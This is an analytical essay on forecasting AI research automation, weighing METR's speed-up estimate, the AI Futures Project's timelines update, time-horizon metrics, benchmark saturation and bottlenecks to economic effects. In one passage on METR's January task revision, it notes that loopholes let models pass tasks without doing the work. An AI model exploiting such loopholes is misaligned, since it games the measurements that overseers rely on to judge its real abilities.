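Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from their current model. Even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

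Critics had accused this group of assuming too much acceleration, and its model then predicted too little. This error supports the group's view of the direction of change, but it is also a reason to distrust the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation and reached no firm conclusion.

They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. The table shows some of the methods behind the new forecast.

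| Method | Allows for further acceleration from automation? | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | No | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported speed-up exponentially | No | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | Yes | February 2027 |

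The accelerating model brings the date forward by only five to seven months compared with the straight line, so most of the change in the forecast comes from the higher current pace. Someone who rejects the accelerating model but accepts METR's estimate could still expect automated research in 2027 or 2028.

The February 2027 date is the least reliable of the four. To get it, Lifland and colleagues discarded nearly all of the model's runs and kept those that its authors had recently considered very unlikely. This is a legitimate way to update if only the model's parameters were off, but if its structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match November 2026 for the wrong reasons. The date moves later when the runs must match an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well.

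METR's estimate is also uncertain. Its range extends down to 1.3, which would have surprised the forecasters much less. A forecaster who had good reasons in August to expect a small speed-up should move a long way towards METR's figure, but not adopt it as if it were a direct measurement.

### Google DeepMind's different account

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect a few weeks earlier and saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment in the organisation. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the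 model's documentation also lists Google DeepMind's thresholds for the automation and acceleration of AI research as not reached. FutureSearch gives a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term refers to AI that helps to build its successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

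These accounts are compatible. AI can be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, if it only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The semiconductor industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling at a steady pace. AI assistance could be playing the same role at Google DeepMind, keeping progress at a steady exponential rate rather than accelerating it. Four releases in five weeks don't show that progress has accelerated, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

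The October findings deserve more weight than the interview because they are based on a measured index. They are a good reason not to apply one company's speed-up to the whole field, but they don't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, since the companies may differ in how much they use AI for research.

### Evidence for an accelerating forecast

Extrapolating acceleration is justified only if the growth rate itself has risen several times on the same measure. AI progress has sped up twice in about three years, first with reasoning models in 2024 and then at Anthropic from late 2025. This makes another speed-up plausible, but the two had different causes, and a series of separate jumps doesn't follow a formula. METR's public time horizons don't clearly show the second speed-up, since the latest doubling time is no shorter than the January estimates for growth since 2024.

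Time horizons rose from just under an hour in February 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026. This rise fits a constant doubling time of 3.8 months, but it also fits a doubling time that started at 4.75 months and shrank by 10% with each doubling. The two curves give similar values today but soon diverge.

| Date | Constant doubling time | Doublings that shrink by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
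| May 2027 | 120 hours | 220 hours |
| November 2027 | 360 hours | 2,100 hours |
| November 2028 | 3,200 hours | Over 200 million hours |

Measurements in May 2027 probably won't show which forecast is right, because METR's estimates for individual models are often uncertain by a factor of two or more. By November 2027 the gap between the forecasts should be large enough to see, if METR has long enough tasks. Until then, the constant doubling time is the better central forecast, and the accelerating curve is a reason to extend the range upward.

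A forecaster could justify acceleration sooner with evidence about its cause. The most useful evidence would be measurements showing that, with compute for experiments held fixed, better AI raises research output faster than new ideas get harder to find. Controlled comparisons of researchers with and without AI would be more convincing than counts of merged code or estimates by staff. Similar results at several companies would also help, as would publishing what METR saw about bottlenecks.

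Even with that evidence, the forecaster has to specify when the acceleration will stop, because the formula does not include an end point. In the forty-month example, acceleration adds only about 17% to the forecast for month 10. By month 24 it multiplies the forecast by more than six, and well before month 40 the forecast is impossible for any physical quantity.

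## Whether the curve measures what is being forecast

A trend can continue as forecast while the conclusion drawn from it turns out wrong. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from about 40 hours in November 2026, it will pass a working month (167 hours) in about July 2027, but companies may not then hand month-long projects to AI or get far more done.

That conclusion follows from the curve only if a longer time horizon reflects greater ability, ability on METR's self-contained tasks carries over to ordinary work, and better work by AI changes how much a company or an economy produces.

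### From score to ability

Time horizons are in hours, which makes them look like a physical quantity. But a task that takes people ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard for an AI model. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian examined the relationship using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. The simplest version of METR's method assumes that

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

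where $p$ is a model's chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes people, $\alpha$ is the model's ability and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off. Each doubling of task length then makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced $\log_2 t$ with $f(\log_2 t)$, where $f$ is a flexible curve that can rise at any pace but never fall. They repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted how the models would do on them. The flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

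The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. If the curve were completely flat from 2 to 30 minutes, a model that could do half of all 2-minute tasks could also do half of all 30-minute ones. Its time horizon would double almost four times without any gain in ability. At METR's original pace, that many doublings would take more than two years.

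This criticism doesn't undermine the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. When they rescaled each model's ability $\alpha$ and plotted it, the points almost coincided with METR's published time horizons. METR estimates each model's horizon from that model's results at every task length, so one flat stretch has little influence. The published horizons therefore track ability well, even where the number of minutes is misleading. This also makes it less likely that the flat stretch explains much of the 2024 speed-up in those horizons.

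The level of the trend is less certain than its slope. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed the doubling time but left the time horizons uncertain by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. At the latest pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of growth, so it hardly affects a forecast of when the trend will reach a given time horizon, but it matters much more for describing what AI can do today.

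Ratios of time horizons are also easy to misread as ratios of capability, because a test can rank models reliably without giving any meaning to "twice as capable". The same progress looks linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index and exponential in time horizons. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* forecasts AI "5,000 times more capable" than GPT-4, but this is a ratio of task lengths. On the linear scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which underlies that index, the same gain would be about 2.8 units.

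### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test can also stop measuring progress while progress continues. Suppose every task on a test takes people four hours, and a model's time horizon is $h$ hours. If doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of success, the model solves a share $h/(h+4)$ of the tasks. The table shows how the score changes if the time horizon doubles every four months.

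| Month | Time horizon | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 11% |
| 8 | 2 hours | 33% |
| 16 | 8 hours | 67% |
| 24 | 32 hours | 89% |
| 32 | 128 hours | 97% |

The score follows an S-curve, even though the growth of the time horizon never slows. Researchers call a test saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it. A forecaster who sees the score rise from 89% to 97% in eight months might think AI progress is stalling, when the test has just become too easy.

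Converting the score back into a time horizon avoids the false plateau but produces very noisy estimates. On a test of 100 such tasks, going from 50 solved to 51 raises the estimated time horizon from 4 hours to about 4.2. Going from 97 to 98 raises it from 129 hours to 196. Near the top, one lucky success or one faulty task can change the estimate more than months of real progress. If three of the tasks are impossible, the score can never pass 97%, and the estimated time horizon stops at 129 hours however good the models become.

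METR had this problem for much of 2026. Cotra explained in March that the tasks were nearly saturated, and that the few very long ones more often relied on guesses about how long people would take to do them. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon".

Another set of tasks, which measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, had the same problem with saturation in September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the model's 50% time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. The same researchers had extrapolated from data up to April and expected such time horizons to exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Even the bottom of the new range is above 7 minutes, so the estimate still shows a gain, though saturation made its size uncertain.

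The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, but this changes how the series is measured partway through. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the changes and removals corrected confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The revision shortened the estimated recent doubling time by about a fifth.

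Very long tasks also take a lot of labour to calibrate. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Timing 30 month-long tasks this way would take ten years of skilled labour, so test designers have to rely more on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty won't necessarily keep rising steadily with length beyond the present range. It could level off again or rise steeply, and METR's straight line would not show it. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, so a time horizon of a working week can now be measured, but that doesn't mean a week-long task is 20 times as difficult as a two-hour one.

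### From tidy tasks to real work

METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work, because each is self-contained and has success criteria that a computer can check. A two-hour task would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, but someone who already knew the project might need far less time. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when graded on the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

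In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak relationship between the two: a METR study of video understanding and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such a field, a time horizon hardly describes what a model can do, even if its trend is straight.

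METR also tested models' judgement in its November update. Models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored, and in a separate exercise the models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

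So AI is improving at this kind of work too, but a forecaster can't extrapolate a curve from two verbal grades a year apart. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

A test of research judgement at Anthropic found a similar weakness. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs on which they had strong and fairly consistent preferences. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

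### Naam's comparison with company data

Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The table shows how many times longer the extrapolated or forecast time horizons were than those in the internal data, at an 80% success rate.

| Forecast | Compared with OpenAI | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-based estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
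| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark-based estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

Dividing the 1 September estimate of 26.7 hours by the ratios gives an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

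OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The first two rows of the table show the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other rows come from fitting METR's success curve to these rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

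| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes Naam's ratio implies and barely above the March figure, which supports both of Naam's claims about OpenAI. But calculating it requires extending the success curve far below the two-hour tasks, so a small change in either success rate would change it a lot.

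The results are quite different at a 50% success rate, where OpenAI's implied time horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times as long as the October figure, a large gap but much smaller than 133-fold. OpenAI's tasks also changed over the period, so some of the growth may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

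One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right measure. Naam converts scores on this index into time horizons, so the 26.7 hours is an estimate from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. The choice of an 80% success rate adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) explains that the success curve has too few parameters to estimate the 50% and 80% time horizons independently. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can even get a shorter 80% time horizon. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% figures are off by an order of magnitude, an error that would greatly affect a 33-fold ratio.

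Another objection is that Anthropic may be far enough ahead of OpenAI and Google to close the 33-fold gap. That gap is about five doublings, so at the latest pace Anthropic would need a lead of a year and a half at real work. The judgement tests included Anthropic's models and showed no sign of such a lead, but it is hard to rule out because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment.

The objection that some delegated tasks are impossible matters because even a modest share of them can greatly shorten a model's measured 80% time horizon. An employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to make an unworkable idea work. Suppose a model's 50% time horizon on possible tasks is two hours and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. If 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible, it has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Its measured 80% time horizon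 then drops to seven and a half minutes, while its 50% time horizon drops only to 84 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% time horizon. People also fail at impossible tasks, so a fair comparison would require knowing how often OpenAI's researchers succeed at the same work.

The hours may not be equivalent either. METR measures how long outsiders take. If OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own researchers would take, and outsiders need four times as long, then a 40-hour METR task would take an OpenAI researcher ten hours, and the 18-fold gap would shrink to less than fivefold.

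A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the low success rate on inference coding, because a system that can do some tasks of that length may still fail at most of them.

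Naam is right that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate the length of the tasks a company can safely delegate to AI. Whether this ruins a forecast depends on how the gap changes. If the time horizon for real work stayed 18 times shorter than the one on METR's tasks, and both doubled every 3.6 months, AI would reach any given time horizon on real work about 15 months after reaching it on METR's tasks. If the time horizon for real work instead doubled only every five months, it would reach 40 hours in about July 2028, and the delay would keep growing. OpenAI's figures fit the slower pace somewhat better, but they cover only seven months at one company.

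### From ability to effects

Even an AI system that does real work well may have a modest effect on total output, because output also depends on the work it doesn't do. If AI does a share $s$ of a project $k$ times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

| Share of the work AI does | AI works 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
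|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

If AI is already fast but does only half of a job, making it ten times faster hardly helps, because the other half still takes as long. Raising its share of the work from 80% to 95% helps much more. AI capabilities can therefore improve for years with little visible effect, and the effect can then grow quickly as AI takes over the last parts of the job, so extrapolating from today's small effects is also risky.

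AI companies are a favourable case, since they have the best access to the technology and strong reasons to use it. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI now run for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher's usage in October would cost $2,400 a day at list prices. These figures measure activity rather than output, however, and OpenAI expects that the overall pace of research will probably not keep up with them, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. Bottlenecks may also explain why Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up, since Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that AI was automating some components of research while people remained involved.

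At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people, and partly relies on Claude to rate them. If the work Claude led had taken no time and AI had not helped with anything else, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate of a roughly doubled pace by October is higher, which is possible if AI also helps with the work that people lead, or if its share has grown since August.

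Checking results can itself become a bottleneck. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Producing results faster is worth less if people have to spend the time saved finding mistakes.

In the wider economy, the delay can be much longer. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920, but the large gains in productivity came mostly in the 1920s. Factory owners had first put electric motors in buildings designed around a central steam engine. The gains came when they rebuilt the factories so that each machine had its own motor. A forecaster in 1900 who perfectly predicted how electric motors would improve could still have been wrong by twenty years about when they would raise output.

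Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly underestimated AI capabilities but not their effects on GDP and employment. Raising its economic forecasts in proportion to its errors on capabilities would have made them less accurate.

Business adoption and profit are closer to the outcome, but they measure different things. Surveys of whether companies use AI count a company whose staff occasionally consult a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised around it. Adoption also has a ceiling of 100%, so it has to level off even if companies keep using AI more intensively. Profit is a stricter measure, but it tends to rise late because companies pay for software, training and reorganisation before they benefit. Competition may also force companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, so AI could raise output a great deal without raising profits much.

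It is usually better to extend the series closest to the outcome one cares about, even if it is shorter and noisier than METR's. For example, someone forecasting AI companies' revenue can start from past revenue. The survey respondents who did this for 2025 still made forecasts that were too low by almost half, but a forecast based on time horizons would also have needed an estimate of how much customers would pay for each extra hour of time horizon.
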